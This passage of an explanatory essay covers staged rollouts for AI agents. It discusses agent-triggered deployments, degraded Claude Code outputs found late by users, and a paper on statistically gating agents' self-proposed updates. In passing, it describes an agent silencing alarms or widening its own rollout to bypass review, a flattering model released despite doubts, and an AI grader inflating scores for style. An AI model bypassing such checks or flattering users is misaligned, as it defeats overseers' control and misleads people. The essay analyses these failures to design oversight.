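As paddo observes, the fastest ways to change a system are often outside the code release process, and more people can use them with less review.

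AI agents can use the same fast routes. The travel company's price list is data, so an agent's correction to the tourist tax may reach every customer at once, even if the company releases its code in stages. The way a change is released should depend on how much it can break, because a new tax rate in a table can do more damage than a hundred lines of code for the help pages.

Some changes to live systems don't involve a release. On 19 October 2025, two copies of an AWS program that manages network addresses interfered with each other. One applied an outdated plan, and the other deleted the record that had just come into use. According to paddo, this took down AWS's DynamoDB database service for nearly three hours and disrupted other services for about fourteen. AWS's rollout waves couldn't contain the error because neither copy was releasing a new version. An agent that repairs live infrastructure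 poses a similar risk and needs limits on each action it takes.

Agents also make changes more frequent. Guillermo Rauch, head of the hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. The total includes previews that never reach the public. If many changes are being tried at once, an alarm may not show which one caused the problem. AWS handles this by rolling back all of a team's current releases in the affected Region, which is safe but also removes working changes.

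The agent that wrote a change shouldn't control its rollout. An agent that can increase the share of customers who receive the change, shorten the wait between stages or silence an alarm can bypass every stage if it wrongly believes the change is harmless.

### Claude Code: complaints that arrived too late

Crashes and failed payments produce a signal within minutes, but poor judgement by an AI model may not. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published an account of weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. As paddo reports, Anthropic traced them to three changes:

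- It had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to make it faster.
- A bug in how the product stored earlier work discarded the model's reasoning.
- A new instruction to write less made the model's code worse.

Anthropic said it had tested a change internally for several weeks without finding any drop in its evaluation scores. Users found the problems while doing their own work.

A short trial could easily have missed them too. A less careful agent still replies, often faster than before, and its code may run at first. The user may discover a mistake only weeks later, when another part of the program depends on that code, and may then blame their own instructions. paddo argues that showing such a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the complaints come three weeks later.

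Adding more users would not solve this, because the missing information is about what happens later. A company could instead keep a small group on the old version for a month or more and compare how often each group's code needs repair. It could also watch for earlier signs, such as how often users undo the agent's edits, but these are ambiguous because people also undo good edits when they change their minds. Keeping some users on the old version also delays any improvement for them.

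For future changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic promised "soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts". During a soak period, a company watches a change for a while before rolling it out further. This helps more if the period is long enough for any harm to appear. At Azure, where the timescale was minutes, the rollout continued before the harm had appeared.

Human testers can sometimes notice problems that measurements miss. paddo compares the case with OpenAI's release of an excessively flattering model a year earlier. OpenAI released the model after it passed the tests, even though some people had said it felt wrong.

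### Agents that propose changes to themselves

Some agents revise their own prompts, memories or tools after reviewing their past work. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a staged pathway for these updates:

1. The agent proposes an update, and the system freezes it so that nobody can alter it during testing.
2. A separate process tests the updated agent on fresh tasks and checks fixed rules, such as limits on its permissions and spending.
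3. The updated agent does a limited amount of real work, under conditions set in advance.
4. If it meets them, the system adopts the update permanently.

To pass the tests in the second step, an update must meaningfully improve at least one main objective and keep every protected ability close to its level in a fixed earlier version. Comparing each update only with the one before it would let small losses build up. If each of twenty updates made the agent one point less reliable, it could lose twenty points without failing any comparison. When the owner replaces the fixed version, the replacement must pass a test against the old version, so that the total permitted loss stays known.

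An agent that keeps proposing updates also gets repeated chances to pass by luck, much as engineers get repeated false alarms by checking a trial too often. Lonkar therefore makes the test stricter each time. For the *j*th proposal, with *R* measures and a total permitted error of α, each measure gets two error allowances of:

3α / (π² × *j*² × *R*)

One covers chance variation in the test results, and the other covers uncertainty about the grader. The allowances shrink fast enough that they add up to no more than α, even over an endless series of proposals.

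The grader needs a separate check because it is often an AI model, and it may score an update higher for its style even when the work is no better. Lonkar would grade a separate sample of tasks with a more trusted method, such as a panel of people or an exact automatic check. The system would then subtract the grader's overestimate, plus a margin for uncertainty.

Lonkar tested only these statistics, using simulated scores and no actual agent. Each condition had 3,000 series of ten proposed updates. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, and an update needed an improvement of 0.05 to pass. When the grader overstated the change by 0.25, a harmful update looked like an improvement of 0.15. A rule that used the grader's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, while the corrected rule accepted none. When the grader overstated the change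 by only 0.10, neither rule accepted a harmful update.

The correction needs a lot of data. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the corrected rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000, it accepted them all. In a planning example with three measures, Lonkar's cautious formula requires about 254,000 observations to judge the first update, including about 203,000 that use the trusted method. Few companies could pay people to grade that many tasks for one change to a prompt.

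The correction also fails if the trusted sample doesn't resemble the real test. In another simulation, the grader overstated scores by 0.05 in that sample and by 0.25 in the real test. The corrected rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 series.

The limited trial in the third step is still a proposal, and the statistical guarantee doesn't cover it. Lonkar recommends setting limits on traffic, tools and spending beforehand, and using either fixed stopping rules or a test that allows repeated checking, as Netflix's does. The agent must not change itself during the trial, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed.

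Lonkar thinks a small share of real traffic may be enough to test an update to an agent that only summarises documents. If an agent can edit records or trigger actions elsewhere, a safer trial would record what the updated agent would have done without carrying it out, or require approval for each action, because restoring the old prompt can't undo an email the agent has already sent.
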